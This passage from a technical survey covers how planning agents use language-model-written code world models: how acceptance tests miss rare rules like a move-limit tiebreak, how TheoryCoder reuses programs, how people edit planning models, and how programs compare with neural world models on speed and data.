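Aguilar Martín built a game to test this by adding a rule to a small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues. The original is played with infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5 × 5 board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. If the game lasts 100 moves, counting both sides, it is a draw. In the new version, the player with more pieces at that point wins.

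The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5 per cent. Most random games end before the limit, and many that reach it have equal numbers of pieces. Aguilar Martín estimates that the tiebreak decides about half of all games between skilled players, here meaning MCTS planners. That looks too high, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit, and in two of the study's own measurements 43 and 28 per cent of skilled games did so. Even 28 per cent is far above the 3 to 7 per cent of random games that reach the limit.

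Aguilar Martín then gave a planner the original game, without the tiebreak, as its world model. This program was written by hand so that only the missing rule could affect the result. It scores 100 per cent on any acceptance test in which the tiebreak decides none of the random games, and it is right about at least 98 per cent of the states the planner visits. Yet in 2,400 games against the same planner with the true rules, the planner using this program scored only 0.404, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides had the true rules, the score was 0.495.

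The missing rule worsened play by an average of 0.091. This difference ranged from 0 to 0.19 across 20 batches of games, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average was 0.065 to 0.117.

The missing rule causes both kinds of error. The program omits a danger because it doesn't predict that a player who is behind at move 100 loses. It predicts a draw instead, which creates a false opportunity by making playing for time look like a way to save the game. These errors barely lower the program's accuracy because positions at the move limit with unequal pieces make up less than 1 per cent of the states visited.

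Programs written by a language model had the same weakness. In each of 20 runs, Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4-mini the rules without the tiebreak and a sample of about 40 random games, which also served as the acceptance test. Nine programs passed, all in runs where the tiebreak decided none of the sample games. These programs scored 0.154 below the fair baseline. The loss was probably larger than for the handwritten program because these programs had other faults too. In ten other runs, the sample included a game decided by the tiebreak, and all ten programs failed. The remaining program failed because it got the ordinary rules wrong. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and came within 0.024 of the baseline.

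### Games where the test is enough

Aguilar Martín found no such gap in small games with complete rules. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote 30 programs for 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe, the original chess variant and Trike, in which the players move a shared pawn. The 23 programs that passed their tests were also right about nearly all the states the planner visited, where their accuracy was at most 0.008 lower than on the tests.

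Aguilar Martín checked a program for ordinary tic-tac-toe against all 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 transitions. The only discrepancy was that the program listed legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, and a planner never uses those moves. The check therefore amounts to a proof that the program is correct for planning. Exhaustive checking doesn't scale far, since Trike on a board of side six already has more than three million reachable states.

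Rules that are rare in random play but important in skilled play proved hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and those that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games. If a planner could force an outcome, random players usually reached it by chance too. The chess variant was different because skilled players keep their generals alive long enough to reach the move limit.

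### The chance of missing a rule

If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, it fails to do so with probability $1-r$. In $N$ independent games, the rule never appears with probability $(1-r)^N$. The omission does harm only if the test misses it and the planner then plays worse because of it, so

$$\text{expected harm}=\text{play cost}\times(1-r)^N.$$

Each test game reveals the tiebreak rule with probability $r = 0.0253$, and the harm to play from missing it is 0.091. A test of 40 games misses the rule with probability $0.9747^{40}\approx 0.36$, so the expected harm is 0.033. With 200 games, the probability of missing the rule falls to 0.006 and the expected harm to 0.0005.

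Aguilar Martín also changed the move limit to make the tiebreak more or less common. The table applies the same play cost of 0.091 to three of these limits. (Aguilar Martín's own calculation uses a round 0.12, which raises the harm by about a third.)

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected harm | Chance that 200 games miss it | Expected harm |
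|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 0.01 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.070 | 0.26 | 0.024 |

A test needs about $4.6/r$ games to bring the chance of a miss below 1 per cent. That is about 180 for the original tiebreak and 4,600 for a rule that decides one random game in a thousand. The number of independent games matters, rather than the number of transitions, because forty random games contain more than a thousand transitions but only forty endings.

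The formula treats the play cost as constant, which is roughly true here. As the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44 to 7 per cent. The share of skilled games that reached it stayed between 18 and 28 per cent, with no clear trend.

The harm a faulty program does to play also has an upper limit. Suppose two planners use the same random numbers, but one uses the true rules and the other uses the faulty program. They make identical moves until a search runs a part of the program that is wrong. The harm therefore can't exceed the share of games in which that happens, and an error that no search reaches has no effect on play.

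### Why more examples did not help

Aguilar Martín found that a rule usually did not get into the program even when it appeared in the sample, contrary to what the formula assumes. Games from skilled play lowered the program's test score to just under 100 per cent, which revealed that something was missing. But the language model never added the tiebreak, even with 54 real examples and 12 rounds of refinement. Giving a larger model 120 artificial positions reduced its program's accuracy to 0.4 per cent. When Aguilar Martín put the tiebreak into the written rules instead, the program included it at the first attempt and played as well as the true game.

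These trials produced one program per condition. In a larger experiment, two models wrote 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, with fresh games in each round of refinement, and none included the tiebreak. The feedback was partly to blame, because it cut error messages short and never showed the correct result. Aguilar Martín corrected this and produced another 12 programs. The feedback now showed that the true result was a win where the program had a draw, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine were otherwise correct.

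Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate written rules into code and do not infer missing ones. Other evidence supports a narrower conclusion, since WorldCoder learned how teleporters work from experience, without being given any rules, and the agents in ARC-AGI-3 infer whole games. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the models had a written description that seemed complete and data that contradicted it. In one trial, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatches and decided that its draw "already matched the specification". The models might have done better with no rules than with incomplete ones.

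A neural world model has no written rules. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner exploited a model that predicted a robot arm would pick up a cube even when the grip missed it. Retraining the model on the planner's failed attempts, then retraining the planner on the corrected model, raised success on the harder problems from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent. With a second world model, two rounds of this retraining raised it from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent.

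### Beacon

In a second game, Beacon, the error is in the inference function, which works out what a player cannot see. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, one of two moves is safe and the other loses immediately. The safe move depends on the player's type, so a player who knows the rules always survives, and the opponent can infer the type from the moves. After the last turn, each player guesses the other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins.

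Two players with correct inference functions always draw. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty function that is correct until the final guess, when it returns the wrong type. A game reaches that guess only if both players survive all their turns, which two random players do once in 65,536 games, so a test of 2,000 random games has a 97 per cent chance of never reaching it. The faulty function passed all 8,156 checks in such a test, and a player using it then lost all 1,200 games.

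Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a planner that used the true rules. This game reached the final guess, and the function failed 4 of 8,190 checks. The function still passed more than 99.9 per cent of the checks, so it was rejected only because the test required a perfect score.

A test of transitions alone would have missed the error even with skilled games, because a transition records the full state, not what each player can see. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. When the written rules left out the hidden square, a language model wrote a program with perfect transition accuracy, but its inference function was right only 18 per cent of the time.

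### A wall that hardly mattered

Aguilar Martín designed the tiebreak and Beacon to defeat a test, but the errors reported in *VisualPatchWorld* (July 2026) arose without any such design. In one of its tasks, an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The study placed the agent next to the wall, away from the door, and pushed it into the wall in each of 48 candidate programs. In 43 of them, the agent went through the wall on every push. The other five didn't model the wall either. In four of these, the agent moved towards the goal whatever the action was.

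The selected programs let the agent walk through a wall, which is an obvious false opportunity for a planner. Planners that used these programs still reached the goal in about 94 per cent of attempts. They always reached it with the true simulator, so the missing wall can have lowered the success rate by at most about six percentage points. A tested routine for walls did not fix the error, because only 21 of the 892 recorded transitions touched the wall, too few to set the routine's constants correctly.

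The limit on the robot arm's elbow was also rare in the record, but it mattered much more. Removing it from a program lowered success from about 98 to 83 per cent. The prediction errors would not have distinguished the two cases.

*VisualPatchWorld* also compared prediction error with planning success. Among the six candidates that Qwen3.5 wrote for each task, lower error went with better planning in the two-room, arm and cube tasks. The link was weak in PushT, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into position. None of the six PushT candidates modelled the contact between agent and block, and planning failed with the one that had the lowest error. Among eight later PushT programs with better contact physics, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.90, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

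Prediction error separated broken programs from working ones better than it ranked the working ones. The correlation was −0.15 for 11 working arm programs and 0 for seven working cube programs. The arm program with the lowest error succeeded in only 77 per cent of attempts because it lacked the elbow limit. Dainese and colleagues found the same mismatch between accuracy and return in their benchmark.

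### Finding the error before the planner does

Many agents skip even the simplest check, which is to compare a model's predictions with recorded transitions. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined 9,170 programs that a language model wrote during 100 published plays of ARC-AGI-3 games. Only 145 contained a function for predicting the next state, and just six of those made this comparison, though some checks may have taken place outside these programs.

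In one of these plays, a bar on the screen showed how many moves were left. The model planned as if each move used up four cells, which matched eight of its measurements but contradicted three. Its program predicted that a 45-action plan would end with eight cells to spare, but the game ended at action 22.

A check can also miss errors in rules it doesn't test. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) accepts a program if it runs and never breaks certain declared conditions. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed this check, although none had all the rules right.

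Games played by a planner that uses the learned program are good at exposing false opportunities, because the planner pursues them. But the planner may never reach an omitted danger that only a skilled opponent would bring about, so the test also needs games by a planner with the true rules. Aguilar Martín shows how much such games add. If the program passes $N$ independent test games drawn after it is finished, then with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that another game of the same kind touches an error is at most $\ln 20/N$, or about $3/N$. For 2,000 random games this limit is 0.15 per cent, but it is of little use for judging skilled play. If half of the 2,000 games come from a skilled planner instead, the limit for that planner's games is about $6/N$, or 0.3 per cent.

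Generating skilled play requires the true game, which Aguilar Martín had as code. But an agent in an unknown environment can only collect such games by playing them, and it may lose while doing so.

In adversarial search, a tester looks for a state where the model is wrong instead of waiting for play to reach one. In Beacon, a depth-first search found the error after 17 states. Beacon suits this method unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one branch to follow. In most games the branches multiply, and a search that finds no error can rule errors out only if it has covered every reachable state.

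Versions that take less work target a particular weakness. *VisualPatchWorld* pushed the simulated arm as far as it would go for ten steps from 40 recorded states. Planning succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts with programs that kept the elbow within its limit, and in 77 to 86 per cent with programs that let it pass the limit. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes tests that place a game directly in the state of interest. For the tiebreak, a tester could start at move 99 with one side a piece ahead, making a rare event nearly certain, but the tester would have to suspect that the move limit mattered.

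*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) suggests how much targeted testing could help. In ten games written by GPT-5.6 Sol, normal play was enough to check 10 per cent of the written requirements. Adding playtests aimed at the rest raised the share to 73.4 per cent.

The plan executor in Rodionov's agents stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction. This works well when the program predicts an opportunity that doesn't exist. For example, an agent that walks into a locked door loses one action and gains a transition that contradicts its program. Stopping can also catch a danger that gives some warning, like the shrinking bar. It doesn't help with the tiebreak, because the first mismatch appears only when the agent loses the game.

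**Completing the written rules.** Adding the missing rule to the text was the only repair that worked for the tiebreak. It needs no extra games, but someone has to know the rule. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, checking whether a program matches its written rules. A second language model from a different family writes the game again without seeing the first program. The system then plays both versions with the same random seeds and rejects the game if any outcome differs. This can reveal a misread rule, but it can't be relied on to reveal one that the text leaves out, because both programs are likely to omit it.

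These defences work best together. Tests on skilled play can show that a rule is missing. A person or a language model can then work out what it is, and the written rules are the most reliable place to add it. Stopping when the model's predictions don't match what happens limits the damage from any remaining errors.

### From built-for-purpose games to ordinary ones

The factor $(1-r)^N$ applies to any test that samples independent episodes. The 0.091 drop in playing performance does not generalize in the same way, because it was measured in one game, against one opponent, with a planner that ran 600 simulations per move. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak because it was rare and important, and does not claim that most games contain such a rule. The Connect Four results suggest that many don't.

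The conditions for this failure also occur in tasks that nobody designed to produce it. In gin rummy, for example, random players seldom reach the end of a round. The clearest case is the block-stacking task of Six and colleagues, where one error that no demonstration had exposed cut success from 95 per cent to zero, a far greater loss than the tiebreak caused. By contrast, the missing wall in *VisualPatchWorld* was an equally plain error but had almost no effect. None of these studies measures how often programs for ordinary tasks pass a test and then fail because of a rare rule.

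## TheoryCoder and corrected planning models: reuse and human editing

Aguilar Martín's programs included the missing tiebreak only after a person added it to the written rules. People also have to revise correct programs when the environment changes, and an agent that moves to a new game has a similar problem. WorldCoder carried a program through five Minigrid worlds, and PoE-World's rules worked in altered Atari games. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) divides the world model into two layers so that one can stay the same.

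The TheoryCoder agent has two layers. The upper layer contains abstract actions, such as "move to", written in the planning language PDDL. The lower layer is a Python transition function, which predicts how each button press changes the state of a particular game. GPT-4o writes and corrects this function.

### From "move to the flag" to button presses

In a grid with an agent, a flag and four buttons (up, down, left and right), the abstract action `move_to` has one effect, that two objects overlap. A standard PDDL planner reads the goal and returns the plan `move_to agent flag`, which contains no button presses. To find them, TheoryCoder tries each button press on its own in the Python program, then every pair, and so on. After each simulated press, a short function checks the predicate "agent overlaps flag". If the flag is two cells above the agent, the search finds "up, up" after at most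 20 sequences. For a longer plan, TheoryCoder searches for the presses for one abstract action at a time and joins the results.

GPT-4o writes the first version of the Python function from a description of the game and up to ten random actions. If a plan fails in the real game, GPT-4o receives the predicted and actual transitions and corrects the function.

Sometimes the search finds no sequence at all, so there is no failed plan to learn from. This can happen in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. In one level, the player has to line up the words "rock", "is" and "flag" to turn the rock into a flag. If the program lacks this rule, the search can't find key presses that produce a flag to overlap. TheoryCoder then tries other abstract actions whose preconditions hold, such as `form_rule rock is flag`. The program already predicts how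 words move, so the search can find key presses for this action. In the real game, the rock then turns into a flag, which the program didn't predict. GPT-4o receives this mismatch, labelled with the name of the abstract action, and adds the rule. The search for the flag can then succeed.

When a goal was unreachable, WorldCoder's language model would invent a rule. TheoryCoder collects evidence first, but it can explore only through the abstract actions it already has.

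Some corrections took several attempts. In a level where a rock and a pool of "goop" destroy each other, GPT-4o's first version removed only the rock. The second removed the goop when the player touched it, the third made an irrelevant change to the flag, and the fourth was correct.

### What reuse saved

Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that planned each level directly. o1 had up to six attempts per level and received the results of its failed plans.

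| Game | Levels | Levels o1 failed | Calls to o1 | TheoryCoder's calls to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 5 | 49 | 2 |
| *Baba Is You* | 13 | 5 | 39 | 7 |

TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels, and in 31 of them it reused its Python function without calling the language model. Counting calls favours TheoryCoder by design, since o1 needs at least one per level, so failures are better evidence. In *Baba Is You*, o1 failed four levels even when given the true transition function and a winning abstract plan, so its main difficulty was working out the individual moves.

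The function learned for *Baba Is You* also solved all 40 levels of *Baba Is AI*, a version of the game with different graphics, without further learning.

The abstract actions mainly reduced search time. In one Sokoban level, planning took 0.4 seconds with them and 150 seconds without them. In another, it took 25 seconds with them, while the search without them reached its 500-second limit. They didn't reduce the number of calls to GPT-4o in Sokoban or Push Boulders, where its first program was correct.

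### Who writes the abstract actions

In these experiments, people wrote all the abstract actions, their predicates and the PDDL description of each level. They wrote a separate set for each game, so the results don't show that abstract actions carry over between games. Some actions contained advice on how to play. The Sokoban action, for example, includes the instruction to put one box at a time into a hole without getting another box stuck.

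TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, uses GPT-4o to write its own PDDL actions and the Python functions that check their predicates. GPT-4o receives the first state of a game, a description in words and a few toy examples, such as an action "eat" with the effect "eaten". In a simple labyrinth, it wrote an action for moving onto an object, which the agent reused in a maze and in Sokoban.

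Over 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, compared with 268,000 when it started each task from scratch and 438,000 for WorldCoder. Almost nine tenths of the tokens saved by reuse came from three BabyAI levels that combine picking up keys with unlocking doors. TheoryCoder-2 had learned both skills in easier levels and needed only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens for each of the three. It was the only agent to solve two of them, and no agent solved the third.

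People still chose the order of the tasks and wrote the descriptions. The BabyAI description, for example, explains that a locked door needs a key of its colour. The learned predicates also depended on how people had named things. GPT-4o wrote functions that wrongly assumed an open door disappears when the state listed open and closed doors as separate kinds of object, but its functions were consistently correct when each door was one object with fields for closed and locked.

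### People as editors

People were correcting planning models drafted by language models before any of these agents existed. In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write the preconditions and effects of 41 actions in PDDL for *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. More than half of the actions were for a household robot with one arm. The drafts contained 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, which an automatic checker can find. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects, which a syntax checker can't find because the PDDL is valid. For example, the action for picking up an object did not account for other objects stacked on top of it.

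Graduate students who knew PDDL found the factual errors and described them in ordinary English, for instance that an item can no longer be picked up after it has been mashed. GPT-4 then changed the code. Fixing the 56 errors took 59 messages, because one message had to be repeated and two corrections introduced new mistakes. With the corrected models, a standard planner solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the delivery tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 15 per cent of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. The message count doesn't include the work of finding the errors among more than 400 parameters and conditions, which Guan and colleagues left to experts.

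A person can also supply examples instead of explanations. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared repair methods on 12 planning models with conditions and effects added or removed at random. The examples served as tests, and consisted of plans that had to work and plans that had to fail at a given step. An older method that searches for the smallest repair passes every test by construction, but it found only 41 per cent of the true corrections. The language model GLM 5.2 found 83 per cent without being given the tests, because it could infer from an action's name what the action should do. However, its repaired models passed only 82 per cent of the tests, and no language model exceeded 92 per cent even when given the tests. A sensible combination would have a language model propose repairs and an exact check reject those that fail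 the tests.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), a person points out which property of a short, readable specification is wrong, and a language model fixes it. The repairs made some kinds of error rarer, but they resolved five errors in objectives and constraints and introduced six new ones of the same kind.

In *SimStep* (2025), Kaputa, Rajaram and colleagues studied 11 teachers who made science simulations with a language model. Before any code existed, the teachers could correct diagrams of the concepts and their relationships. The teachers found this stage easy, but correcting the finished simulation took more mental effort, and one teacher struggled to describe what was wrong. Editing code directly is simple if the user knows which line to change. In *VDAWorld* (2025), changing the code for the Game of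 Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, creates a new world.

### A building where the doors need a badge

Suppose an agent has learned to open locked doors with keys of the same colour, then moves to a building where every locked door needs a badge. The code below is a simplified version of TheoryCoder-2's program for BabyAI. `s` maps the name of each kind of object to the cells that contain it, and `ahead` is the cell in front of the agent.

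```python
elif action == "pickup":
    for name, cells in s.items():
        if "key" in name and ahead in cells:
            carrying.append(name)
            cells.remove(ahead)
            break
elif action == "toggle":
    for name in [n for n in s if n.startswith("locked_")]:
        colour = name.split("_")[1]
        if ahead in s[name] and f"{colour}_key" in carrying:
            s[f"open_{colour}_door"] = s.pop(name)
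```

The obvious repair changes one line:

```python
        if ahead in s[name] and "badge" in carrying:
```

But in this program, "pickup" works only on objects with "key" in their name. An agent that starts without the badge can never pick it up, so the planner still finds no route through a locked door.

The last line contains another old assumption, that there is only one locked door of each colour. It moves the whole entry for a colour from "locked" to "open". If the new building has five grey doors, one use of the badge opens all five in the program, and the planner may then send the agent to a door that is still locked.

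The upper layer may need less work. In the hand-written PDDL actions for BabyAI, `unlock` accepts any object as the key, and separate facts list which object unlocks which door. Someone has to replace those facts but can leave the action as it is.

After the edit, the agent should re-run its old transitions and record some new ones:

| Transition | Expected result in the new building |
|---|---|
| Old: turn, walk, or bump into a locked door | Same as before |
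| Old: pick up or drop a key | Same as before |
| Old: open a locked door with its key | The door now stays locked |
| New: pick up the badge | The agent holds the badge |
| New: use the badge on one of two grey doors | Only that door opens |
| New: try a locked door without the badge | The door stays locked |

WorldCoder's acceptance test would reject the edited program because the recorded transitions still include doors that opened with keys. Deleting those transitions would let the program pass, but the agent would then lose the rule for the old building. A better fix is to add the building to the state and have the program look up what opens each door in that building. The program can then reproduce both sets of transitions.

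### Choosing what to keep

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a form of reuse besides editing the old program. Its agent keeps a library of Python classes for objects, such as containers, and short procedures that use them. After each episode, a language model updates the library, and the system accepts the update only if every procedure still runs. This check catches a procedure that calls a deleted function, but not one that runs and gives the wrong answer. The agent completed more tasks than WorldCoder in all three test environments. In a science simulation, for example, it completed 34.8 per cent of tasks and WorldCoder completed 24.2 per cent. In the household tasks of AlfWorld, however, it completed 41.7 per cent, while an agent that kept its lessons as ordinary text completed 60.1 per cent.

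*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps general rules fixed and changes which objects fill the roles in them. For example, one rule might be that a source yields a resource to a player with the right tool. If stone starts to yield diamonds, RoleWorld puts diamonds in the resource role. It accepts a change only if the new version explains everything observed so far in the episode better than the old version does.

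| What the agent keeps | What changes for the badge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program (WorldCoder) | Every line that assumes a key | Missing one of those lines |
| A library of classes and procedures | The class for doors | Procedures that run but describe the old doors |
| General rules with changeable roles (RoleWorld) | Which object opens doors | No rule for a new kind of interaction |
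| Only the abstract actions (TheoryCoder) | The facts about what unlocks what, and a new Python function | Relearning details that had not changed |

### Whether one long program is brittle

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* compares a world model written as one large program to an overcomplicated machine, because the program tries to model every transition. The badge example suggests another weakness, that changing one rule can require edits in several parts of the code.

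RoleWorld earned more reward than WorldCoder in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but the results don't show that fixed rules with changeable roles are better than editable code. The experiments used seven altered versions of the survival game Crafter, where cows may attack or stone may yield diamonds. Both systems first learned the ordinary game, then adapted during play. With GPT-5.6 Luna choosing the actions, the average reward was 8.1 for RoleWorld and 2.7 for WorldCoder. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, it was 6.5 and 2.5. But RoleWorld also turns its rules into advice for the language model that chooses the actions. Without this advice, its reward with Qwen3-8B fell to 1.2, below WorldCoder's.

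TheoryCoder's lower layer is also a single Python function, and it worked in all 40 levels of *Baba Is AI*. Because the rules were largely the same across those levels, this shows only that one program can keep working when the levels look different.

*World Editing* (Ku, Law and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of editing. It tested coding agents on modifying *Minecraft* and *Terraria*, commercial games far larger than any program in these studies. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96.3 per cent of edits to a single property, such as a weapon's damage, and 81.5 per cent of edits to the rules of behaviour, which is roughly what the badge requires, but only 48.1 per cent of edits that involved several connected systems. Most failed edits still built and loaded without an error. Across all the agents, 43 per cent of the behavioural failures in the multi-system edits came from new content that didn't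 work correctly when it interacted with existing systems.

The size of a program therefore matters less than how many places repeat the rule that changes. If "pickup" and "toggle" both used one list of things that open doors, adding the badge would take only one new entry, however many files the code was in. A library that repeated the assumption in several classes would have the same weakness as the program above.

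Ku and colleagues also checked the edits for unintended changes and found few. However, only 30 of the 110 tasks included these checks, and most of those tasks were single-property edits, where side effects are least likely.

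## Speed and data: programs compared with neural world models

An agent that reuses a program doesn't have to learn the same rules twice. How efficient the method is in the first place depends on four quantities: the number of steps the agent takes in the real environment, the number of language-model calls used to write the program, the time to simulate one step, and the time to search for a plan. Researchers often call a method efficient because one of these is low, even when another is high.

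The time per simulated step matters because a planner simulates many steps. In the corridor, trying all 16,384 sequences of seven actions requires about 115,000 simulated steps. This search takes about six seconds at 50 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) per step, and almost three days at 2.2 seconds per step.

### Time per simulated step

Dainese and colleagues measured both speeds. They timed the programs GPT-4 Turbo wrote, then timed GPT-4 Turbo as it predicted each next state directly.

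| Environment | Language model | Program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2.2 s | 50 µs | 44,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.1 s | 100 µs | 61,000 |
| Humanoid | 146.7 s | 100 µs | about 1.5 million |

The programs were roughly ten thousand to a million times faster, and none of the language model's predictions was accurate. But the Humanoid program is fast partly because it leaves out most of the physics, so 100 µs is not the speed of an accurate simulation.

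A language model is also unusually slow for a neural network, and many neural world models use networks thousands of times smaller. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) timed a network with 1.4 million parameters that predicts 45 measurements of a four-legged robot's body. On a 2017 laptop, one step took 953 µs, about ten times as long as a step of the HalfCheetah program. When the laptop simulated 8,192 robots together, the average fell to 31 µs per step, less than for any of the three programs. The computers and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but neither time is four orders of magnitude longer than the programs' times.

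Code can be slower than a neural network when the physics is complicated. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a physics simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The network simulated a humanoid robot more than ten times as fast as the simulator at the usual batch sizes, and up to 62 times as fast with 64,000 copies of the robot. For each control step, the simulator calculates four smaller steps, while the network predicts the result directly.

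As *Agentic World Modeling* explains, a network does the same amount of computation however complex the system is, whereas explicit simulation needs more as complexity grows. In *VDAWorld*, for example, programs for the Game of Life ran about 100 times as fast as programs for thermodynamics. A simple program can still run faster than a large network. *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model* (2026) timed four image-predicting models on one GPU, and they produced between 36 and 205 frames per second, taking 5 to 28 milliseconds per frame.

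### Time to find a plan

For continuous actions, Dainese and colleagues' planner samples 1,000 sequences of 100 actions, shifts its next samples towards the best 100 sequences, and runs 20 such rounds. One plan therefore requires two million simulated steps, which would take a little over three minutes at the HalfCheetah program's speed and 141 days at GPT-4 Turbo's.

Ahmed and colleagues timed complete decisions in Atari games. WorldCoder's planner took 46 ms per action, while a language model that chose actions itself took 1.29 seconds. PPO, whose network maps the current state to an action without planning, took 76.5 µs. Planning with neural world models can also be slow. In the comparison in *G²WAM* (2026), the navigation system EvoWorld took 8.7 seconds to choose an action because it reprocessed the scene's geometry for every simulated route.

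An agent can avoid this search by training a controller inside the world model beforehand, as Dreamer does. Neural world models have an advantage here because they are differentiable, so calculus can show how to change each action to raise the predicted reward. Ordinary Python with `if` statements doesn't provide this information. Liao and colleagues used it to match the best result of PPO trained inside the same kind of model, with about 1/64 as many simulated steps.

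### Calls and steps needed to learn

The language model calls that write a program are a one-time cost, and often a small one. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on them for the whole study of rare rules, and Dainese and colleagues spent about $62, including prototypes. Replay verification in ARC-AGI-3 was more expensive, roughly tripling the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

Comparing agents' data efficiency is fair only when they reach similar scores. In *Flappy Bird*, WorldCoder used 514 steps and 30 calls, but its agent scored only 1. PPO needed two million steps and then played almost without failing.

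Dainese and colleagues compared their programs with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), using the same records of at most about 1,000 steps for both. CQL is an offline reinforcement learning method, which learns from a fixed record. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and deliberately gives low estimates to actions missing from the record. CQL uses neural networks but has no world model, so the comparison does not test the programs against neural world models.

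| Discrete environment | Random play | CQL | Planner with GPT-4 Turbo's program | Planner with the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Cliff Walking | −1,169.2 | run failed | −100 | −100 |
| Taxi | −798.5 | −740 | −408.8 | −124.5 |
| CartPole | 24.4 | 317.6 | 310.4 | 494 |
| Mountain Car | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −295 | −494.2 | −500 |

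Dainese and colleagues conclude that programs suit discrete actions better and CQL suits complex physics, but the discrete results support this less clearly. The programs have a large lead in Taxi, but one of their other wins came from a failed CQL run, and CQL is well ahead in Acrobot, where even giving the planner the true environment did not help. CQL won ten of the twelve continuous environments, losing only Pendulum and, narrowly, Reacher. Each figure is an average over ten episodes, and CQL overfit its small training datasets.

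Newer language models have not reversed the result on continuous tasks. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reran GIF-MCTS with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten robot tasks, and it scored below the published CQL figures on nine of them.

### Code that starts with the rules

Schwoebel and colleagues compared code with trained models on the same symbolic states. Six of the eleven authors work for Quome, which develops OpenWorld, the framework that builds the programs. One test world simulates a software team. Shipping a task adds one unit of technical debt, then adds one bug for every full four units of debt. Other actions remove bugs or debt.

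A small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote the program from these written rules without seeing any transitions. A neural network and a nearest-neighbour memorizer each learned from 10,000 random transitions. The memorizer finds the recorded situation most like the current one and copies its outcome. The table gives their results on ten probes, test transitions chosen to cover every branch of the rules. A second set of probes uses numbers ten times as large.

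| Model | Correct probes | Correct probes at ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Program, from the written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 50% | 0% |
| Memorizer | 30% | 0% |

The memorizer also completed all eight of its 20-step simulations without an error. The simulations stayed close to situations in its record, so this was no evidence that it had learned the rules. The 30 per cent figure depends on the choice of probes. In a later comparison over two worlds, a memorizer got every ordinary-scale probe right, but still none at ten times the scale.

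Schwoebel and colleagues then tested planning. The score was the number of tasks shipped, minus bugs and half the debt, after twelve actions. A planner using the program scored 7.5, the same as one using the true rules. A simple rule of thumb without a world model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that used Qwen to predict each next state scored 0.0. This last result is weak evidence that bad predictions are worse than none, because the planner looked only two steps ahead instead of three and treated any reply it could not read as "nothing changed".

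The program had a large advantage in these tests because it only had to translate rules that the other models had to discover. In another experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues removed this advantage by showing Qwen transitions but no rules. Its program then got only 43 per cent of the probes right, compared with 40 per cent for the network. At ten times the scale, the program still got 43 per cent right, while the network got zero. A formula that is right for small numbers usually works for large ones too, but nothing makes a network continue the pattern outside its data.

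Two larger language models did no better, with 33 and 43 per cent. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because random actions seldom build up enough debt to reveal how it causes bugs. In a simplified version with 108 candidate rules, an agent that chose informative actions found the right rule after 11.2 transitions on average. Random actions left two of five hidden rules unresolved.

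### What neural world models achieve, and with how much data

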